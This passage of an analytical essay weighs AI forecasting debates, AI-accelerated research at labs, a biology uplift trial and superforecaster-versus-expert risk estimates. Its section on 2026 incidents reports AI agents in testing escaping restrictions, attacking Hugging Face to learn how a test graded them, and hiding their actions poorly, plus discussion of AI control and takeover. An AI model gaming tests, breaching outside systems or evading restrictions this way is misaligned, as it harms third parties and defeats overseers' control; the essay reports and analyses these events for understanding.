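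*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, which also produced *AI 2027*, objects to the argument about deployment too. It argues that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most careful adopters, when the boldest will set the pace of adoption. Hospitals may take decades to approve a complex prediction tool, but the post cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without their institutions' involvement. A defender of Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan still makes the decision.

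The adopters who matter most in *AI 2027* are AI companies, governments and armed forces. The post cites a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. In 2025, the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies, more than a year earlier than in the scenario. Total hours of use are a poor measure of such influence, because an official could take an entire trade policy from a chatbot in one session while adding almost nothing to the national share of AI-assisted work hours.

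The two sides later narrowed their disagreement in a joint essay, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Both expect AI to spread gradually until it can do virtually everything top human experts can. Both also think very rapid, secret progress inside an AI company would be dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such progress would lead to superintelligence, because building powerful AI requires slow feedback from the real world. But they accept that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI begins to improve itself. Their main dispute with the *AI 2027* group is therefore about what AI can do for AI research, which depends little on adoption in the rest of the economy.

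### AI research inside AI companies

*Recursive self-improvement*, as people now usually call it, is a process in which AI develops better AI, which then develops AI that is better still. A company could do this with its own models and data centres before it sold the results to anyone. According to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, the computer scientist I. J. Good wrote in 1964 that the first machine smarter than people would set off this process, which he called an "intelligence explosion".

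AI companies already use AI heavily in their research. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, though the company's own models made the ratings. Claude also wrote 80% of Anthropic's new code in May, according to Telling the Future's *Is This the Singularity?*. OpenAI said in September that it had built an "automated research intern" that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But people had to intervene in more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

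The best outside evidence comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. METR concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to the Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. On those figures, other factors alone would have raised the pace to only about 1.2 times its old level.

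Doubling the speed of research is a large effect, but it doesn't mean that the acceleration is self-sustaining. Suppose a new model doubles the speed of a company's research while the company's staff and computers stay the same. If the next model raises the speed to 2.2 times the original and the one after that to 2.3 times, the effect is fading. If they raise it to four times and then eight times, each model takes less time to develop than the last and progress keeps accelerating.

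METR's findings fit a powerful tool better than a runaway process. Anthropic's researchers remained in control and used AI mostly as an assistant. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR's view as saying that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own. Staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, yet the company's progress only doubled. METR considered those estimates very weak evidence. Even if they were right, some of the gain would be lost at later stages, as it was for the developers on GitHub.

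Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested how well AI does research without human direction. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI models, and access to the internet and specialised chips, according to R&D World. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected the results in both cases. Two papers are too few to support a firm conclusion, and the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, which was older than the models Anthropic was using internally by the autumn.

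The situation could change quickly. METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. It also saw no evidence of major obstacles to further progress over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in that conclusion. According to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, a post by a writer who works at OpenAI, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress. Cotra, who now works at METR, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

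There are good reasons to doubt the size of the acceleration:

- Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful from the published report, so outsiders can't check it. McCandlish said that publishing it would help other companies go faster.
- METR measured progress on tasks that are easy to verify, which may exaggerate the real improvement.
- Progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow.
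- Some sceptics think that rapidly growing spending on computing explains Anthropic's progress. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but that may not rule out the computing that researchers use for experiments.

Forecasts of how much AI would speed up AI research have been wrong in both directions. Kokotajlo and Lifland expected too much in 2025. For 2026, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to make research only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast, and METR's own team didn't expect substantial acceleration, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's range starts at 1.3, the top of Greenblatt's.

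Companies can make the same mistake. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR objected that Anthropic's argument did not account for the possibility of substantial acceleration. If METR's November estimate is even roughly right, that acceleration was under way within months. Someone who correctly predicted slow adoption across the economy in 2026 could easily have missed the acceleration.

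### Agents that reached outside systems

In 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computer systems while the companies were still testing them. In the best-known case, in July, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to find out how a test was grading them. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. In September, an OpenAI agent got around internet restrictions during training and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

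None of this depended on how many people use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a paperclip robot would reveal its faults in a small job, before anyone trusted it with a large one. OpenAI's agents also misbehaved early, during a test, but they got out of the test and attacked another company.

Kapoor and Narayanan changed their position in response. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, they concede that they paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They now want much more investment in *AI control*, meaning safeguards outside the model, such as restricting what an agent can access and monitoring what it does. They say known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack.

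Kapoor and Narayanan also find some support for their original view. The damage was relatively small, and the agents were bad at hiding what they had done. The public reacted strongly while AI was still far from able to cause serious harm, as they would expect if dangers emerge gradually. If they are right, companies and governments will get warnings before a catastrophe and have time to act on them.

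That conclusion is less secure than the small damage suggests, because agents that hid their actions well would be missing from the evidence. Detection was also slow. The attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI worked out only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report. Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of other cases in which their models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic, though many may be trivial.

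Paul Christiano, an AI researcher and board member of the OpenAI Foundation, draws a much darker conclusion from the same attack. In lectures that 80,000 Hours published as *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he argues that it developed almost as an attempted AI takeover would. The main differences were that the agents did not treat people as obstacles and did not aim to take control completely. Those differences are large, and we can't infer from the attack how likely future agents are to do these things. But it does show that a company can lose control of its agents before it sells them to anyone.

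### What biology shows about ability, access and harm

Biology is a useful comparison because there is evidence on several steps between what an AI system knows and what someone could do with it. Forecasters underestimated how much AI knew and how seriously OpenAI would take the danger. But when researchers tested whether AI helped beginners in a laboratory, they found no clear benefit.

AI Digest asked forecasters whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings in four areas during 2025. Epoch AI reports the median forecasts and the results.

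| Area | Change in rating | Median probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | OpenAI dropped the category |

The average Brier score for the three resolved questions is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Most of the error comes from the 30% forecast. A model could receive the "high" rating either by helping an expert develop a new kind of threat or by giving someone with basic training enough help to create a known one. Many respondents argued that new kinds of threats would be hard for a model to develop, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But they also didn't expect models to give non-experts meaningful help, and Epoch AI judges that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did.

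These respondents held bold views about AI in general, so habitual caution can't explain their low forecast. Superforecasters and biology experts, who were more cautious, made a similar mistake. As with the mathematics and coding tests, they underestimated AI, expecting it to match expert virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory problems much later than it did.

A randomised trial of 153 novices in 2026 tested whether such knowledge helps people do practical work. All of them attempted a set of laboratory tasks, and some could use AI. On the main outcome, 5.2% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 6.6% of those without it, so a forecast that AI would make no difference would have been close to right.

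However, the result is only weak evidence that AI is harmless, because so few people in either group succeeded. The percentages correspond to four of the 77 people with AI and five of the 76 without it. Even if AI had doubled the success rate, a trial this small would probably not have found a statistically significant effect.

Slow adoption can't explain the result either, because the organisers gave the novices access to AI. A lack of practical skill most likely held them back. Kapoor and Narayanan make a similar point about biological attacks, which also require materials, specialised equipment and know-how that people gain only through practice. They recommend strengthening those barriers, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA more carefully. Such barriers can keep the risk down even if everyone uses AI, and low adoption among ordinary firms won't reduce the risk if the barriers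 fail.

The trial also measured the average effect on 153 beginners, so it can't detect an effect that matters for only one person in ten thousand. But the danger may come from a very small number of unusually capable people. Someone who already has laboratory training but lacks one piece of knowledge might benefit far more than a novice.

OpenAI's "high" rating is compatible with the trial's result because the two measure different things. The rating is the company's own judgement about a model, and companies sometimes choose a higher rating as a precaution. The 30% forecast therefore predicted OpenAI's decision poorly, but perhaps reflected the danger in 2025 better. The trial also used models from mid-2025, whereas GPT-5.2 came out at the end of that year. METR's first trial with software developers was out of date within months, and repeating the biology trial with 2026 models could also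 give a different result.

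## Does accuracy about adoption show whose risk estimates to trust?

Slow adoption directly lowers only some of AI's risks. Accurate adoption forecasts could still support low risk estimates indirectly, by showing that the people who made them judge AI well. So far they give almost no such support, because superforecasters and experts made nearly the same forecasts of AI use at work. Their forecasts of AI benchmarks did differ, and the results modestly favour the experts, who think AI is more dangerous than the superforecasters do.

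### How far apart the risk estimates are

The XPT asked about AI *catastrophe*, in which AI causes the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and AI *extinction*, in which it leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive. The table shows the median estimates of 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts, as reported by the Forecasting Research Institute.

| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
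|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts thought extinction by 2100 was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. But the superforecasters still considered AI about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 or 100 new researchers among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

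Very small probabilities are also hard to measure. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed out that members of the public gave estimates about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as 1 in 10,000, instead of percentages. An institute employee thought the answer format probably affected the tournament's participants less, but nobody had tested this on them.

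Participants who gave high risk estimates for AI tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and biological threats too. Some of the disagreement about AI risk may therefore come from different beliefs about how fragile civilisation is, which forecasts of AI adoption can't test.

### Eight weeks of argument

The institute followed the XPT with an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI spent eight weeks on the project in April and May 2023. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The organisers chose participants who disagreed strongly, so the gap between the groups is larger than in the XPT.

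Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an *existential catastrophe* by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity does not recover for at least a million years.

| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Neither group changed its estimates much, and the discussions did not cause all of the changes. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, three of them because governments and the public had begun to respond to AI risk. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and another corrected a typing error.

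Lack of effort does not explain the remaining gap well. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, the median concerned participant spent 31, and each side could summarise the other's main arguments well.

The groups also largely agreed that AI would become very capable. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would surpass human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They disagreed about what would happen next and how soon. The concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this in 2450.

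The two groups' estimates for the next thousand years were much closer. The concerned group gave a 40% chance of at least one severe outcome, and the sceptics gave 30%. Severe outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human well-being.

Rosenberg and colleagues found that the sceptics were "somewhat anchored" on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from a different precedent, the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived. The sceptics' low risk estimates may therefore come partly from the same habit that led superforecasters to underestimate AI progress on benchmarks. The estimates could still be right, since the world often does change slowly.

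### What would change their minds

The project also looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change people's estimates of the risk. The table gives four of them, all about events by 2030. The last two columns show each group's median estimate of existential risk if the event happened and if it didn't. The medians can come from different people, so they aren't always exactly consistent with each other.

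| Event | Chance, concerned group | Chance, sceptics | Concerned group's risk estimate, yes / no | Sceptics' risk estimate, yes / no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.1% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25% | 10% | 25% / 25% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
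| The median XPT superforecaster puts AI extinction by 2100 at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% / 16.7% | 1% / 0.02% |

The growth question is the most relevant to the defence of cautious forecasters. The median participant in each group would not change their risk estimate at all, whatever the answer. Many saw no clear link between growth and AI risk, or did not think 4% growth would be very surprising. So the participants did not treat AI's near-term economic impact as evidence about its danger. At most, the result could show which group was better at forecasting.

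The question about METR's findings reduced disagreement the most. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average. Most of that reduction would come from concerned participants worrying less if AI still lacked these abilities in 2030. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face does not answer the question, because an evaluator has to conclude that AI has all three abilities.

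Both groups would learn most from changes of mind among people they already trusted. If prominent AI safety researchers became much less worried, the concerned group's estimate would fall sharply, but the median sceptic's would not change. Most of these answers were forecasts that took about ten minutes each, so people might react differently to the real event.

### Do more accurate forecasters see less risk?

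Accuracy in the XPT did not show whose risk estimates to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts also had nearly the same overall accuracy, so their scores give no reason to prefer either group's estimates.

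This is weak evidence that accuracy and risk estimates are unrelated. Few of the questions had resolved, and most of those were not about AI, so the scores mainly measure accuracy on other subjects.

With few questions, luck also hides real relationships. If an accuracy score mixes lasting skill with luck, then

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(share of variation in scores due to skill).

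Suppose the true correlation between skill and risk estimates is 0.3, and skill accounts for a quarter of the variation in scores. The observed correlation would then be about 0.15. Even with scores for all 169 participants, a study would fail to find a statistically significant correlation about half the time.

Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 today, so the XPT's organisers also rewarded participants for accurately predicting one another's answers. The people who did this best gave lower estimates of the risk. Among the top fifth of AI experts on this measure, the median estimate of the risk of extinction by 2100 was 0.24%, below the superforecasters' 0.38%.

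A defender of low estimates could reasonably cite this result, but that top fifth contained only five experts. Superforecasters were better than experts only at predicting other superforecasters' opinions, and many of them already knew one another's thinking. It is also unclear whether skill at predicting opinions carries over to predicting events decades away.

Some forecasters with strong records put the risk from AI higher than the average superforecaster did. A reader of the institute's announcement named the forecasting group Samotsvety, the Metaculus crowd and the forecaster Peter Wildeford, but acknowledged that this selection was small and possibly biased.

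### What one result can show

*Bayes' rule* gives the amount by which a result should change our confidence in one group compared with another:

new odds = old odds × (probability group A gave the result ÷ probability group B gave it).

If both groups gave a result the same probability, that result doesn't change the odds on which group to trust, however accurate their forecasts were. AI-assisted work hours are therefore weak evidence for the superforecasters, because the two groups' median forecasts were similar. For example, if superforecasters had given a 33% chance that the share of work hours assisted by AI in 2027 would be between 7% and 9%, and experts had given 30%, a result in that range would favour the superforecasters by only 1.1 to 1. These probabilities are invented for illustration.

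The four AI results in the XPT are more informative, because the experts' average probability of 24.6% was about 2.5 times the superforecasters' 9.7%.

To see how much this could matter, suppose that the chance of extinction by 2100 is either 3% or 0.38%, as the two groups estimated, and that we start with equal confidence in each estimate. The table weights the two estimates by the new odds. We treat LEAP's groups as if they were the same as the XPT's.

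| Evidence | Odds | Weight on the experts | Combined extinction estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Even | 50% | 1.7% |
| Work hours (invented probabilities) | 1.1 to 1 for superforecasters | 48% | 1.6% |
| Four AI results, counted as one | 2.5 to 1 for experts | 72% | 2.3% |
| Four AI results, counted as independent | 65 to 1 for experts | 98% | 3.0% |

Even these changes are probably too large, because the calculation assumes that whoever forecasts benchmarks or office work better also forecasts extinction better.

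The bottom row is the product of the ratios for the four results, which would be correct only if the results were independent. Suppose instead that both groups were sure a single burst of progress would produce either all four results or none, and that the experts gave this burst a 25% chance and the superforecasters 10%. Then the four results together would favour the experts by 2.5 to 1, the same as any one of them alone. The real figure is probably between 2.5 and 65, but calculating it would require knowing how strongly the forecasters thought the results were linked.

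Multiplying a group's average forecasts can also understate its joint forecast. Suppose one of two people gives each of four results a 90% chance and the other gives each 10%. The average for each result is 50%, and multiplying the four averages gives about 6%. But even if both people treat the results as independent, the first gives all four together a 66% chance and the second almost none, for an average of about 33%, roughly five times as high.

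Better-than-expected AI progress doesn't always support the forecasts of the people who worry most about AI, either. In the adversarial collaboration, the sceptics gave AI a 20% chance of reaching a milestone in solving novel mathematics problems by 2030, while the concerned group gave it 10%. If AI reaches that milestone by then, the result will favour the sceptics' forecast by 2 to 1.

### How much should a surprised forecaster revise?

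Cautious forecasters have a reasonable case for low risk estimates. Most unprecedented disasters that people predict for a particular period do not happen, so someone who gives them all low probabilities will usually score well.

Several of the sceptics' arguments could also still hold despite their errors on benchmarks, because a high score on a mathematics test doesn't refute them. The sceptics thought that killing everyone would be extremely hard, partly because many people live in remote places, and that many separate things would have to go wrong. They also expected people to respond to early signs of danger.

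However, a good record on rare events is weaker evidence of accuracy when forecasts look decades ahead. In one large comparison of superforecasters with other forecasters, the average question was open for 214 days. Estimates of AI risk by 2100 cover a period more than a hundred times as long.

A forecaster who was surprised by how fast AI progressed should revise any part of their risk estimate that depended on slow progress. One sceptic in the adversarial collaboration said his view would be "substantially different" for later centuries, partly because human-level AI would take a long time to arrive. If he now expects it decades earlier, his reasoning implies a higher risk by 2100.

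A survey after the XPT suggests how large such revisions might be. The Forecasting Research Institute asked participants to assume that *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) would exist by 2070. It defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or transform the world as profoundly. The table gives respondents' median estimates of the risk of extinction by 2100.

| | Original AI extinction estimate | Extinction estimate if AGI exists by 2070 |
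|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.225% | 1% |
| Experts | 2% | 6% |

A superforecaster who became certain that AGI would exist by 2070 should therefore raise their estimate more than fourfold, which would still leave it at half the experts' original estimate. The experts' estimate was about nine times the superforecasters' originally and six times on the assumption that AGI would exist by 2070, so different expectations about the arrival of AGI explain only a small part of the disagreement.

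The correction may need to be larger if AGI arrives well before 2070, because people would have less time to make it safe. It should also be larger if the benchmark errors came from a general habit of expecting slow change, because that habit could also have lowered the forecaster's estimates of the other steps towards catastrophe. A forecaster whose errors came only from using old data on AI systems has less reason to doubt those other estimates.

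### What the 2030 questions could settle

If AI has caused no catastrophe by 2030, that will be almost no evidence of which group was right. The superforecasters gave that outcome a 99.99% chance and the experts 99.65%, a ratio of only 1.003. If there is still none by 2050, that will favour the superforecasters by less than 1.05 to 1.

The Forecasting Research Institute lists several XPT questions due in 2030 that could be more useful:

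- whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists
- when the first publicly known advanced AI appears
- how much the US spends on computer research and development
- what share of people in rich countries are in the labour force
- what share of US GDP comes from software and information services.

The AGI question separates the groups most clearly, since superforecasters gave it a 1% chance and experts 9%. A yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1, much more than the existing AI results do if we count those as a single result. A no would favour the superforecasters by only about 1.1 to 1, since both groups expected a no. The answer also depends on the judgement of Bostrom, who could be unusually quick or slow to call something AGI.

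The questions on the labour force and the software industry are closer to what defenders of cautious forecasts care about. But they will help only if the groups' forecasts were far enough apart and the outcome is clearly nearer to one of them. Some other questions due in 2030 can't show which group was more accurate. For example, both groups expected about two international public health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths each.

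METR's findings on dangerous abilities could be the strongest evidence by 2030. If METR or a similar group finds all three abilities, the result will favour the concerned participants over the sceptics by 25 to 1. If not, it will favour the sceptics by about 1.3 to 1.

It is still unclear how much accuracy about 2030 should count towards trust in a forecast for 2100, and the Forecasting Research Institute leaves this open. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warn in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that feedback on such forecasts comes slowly and that good short-term substitutes for long-run outcomes are hard to find. In the adversarial collaboration, one question about economic impact sharply divided the groups. The concerned group gave a 43% chance that growth will exceed 15% in any year before 2070, and the sceptics gave 2%, but if growth never does, that can't be confirmed for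 more than forty years.
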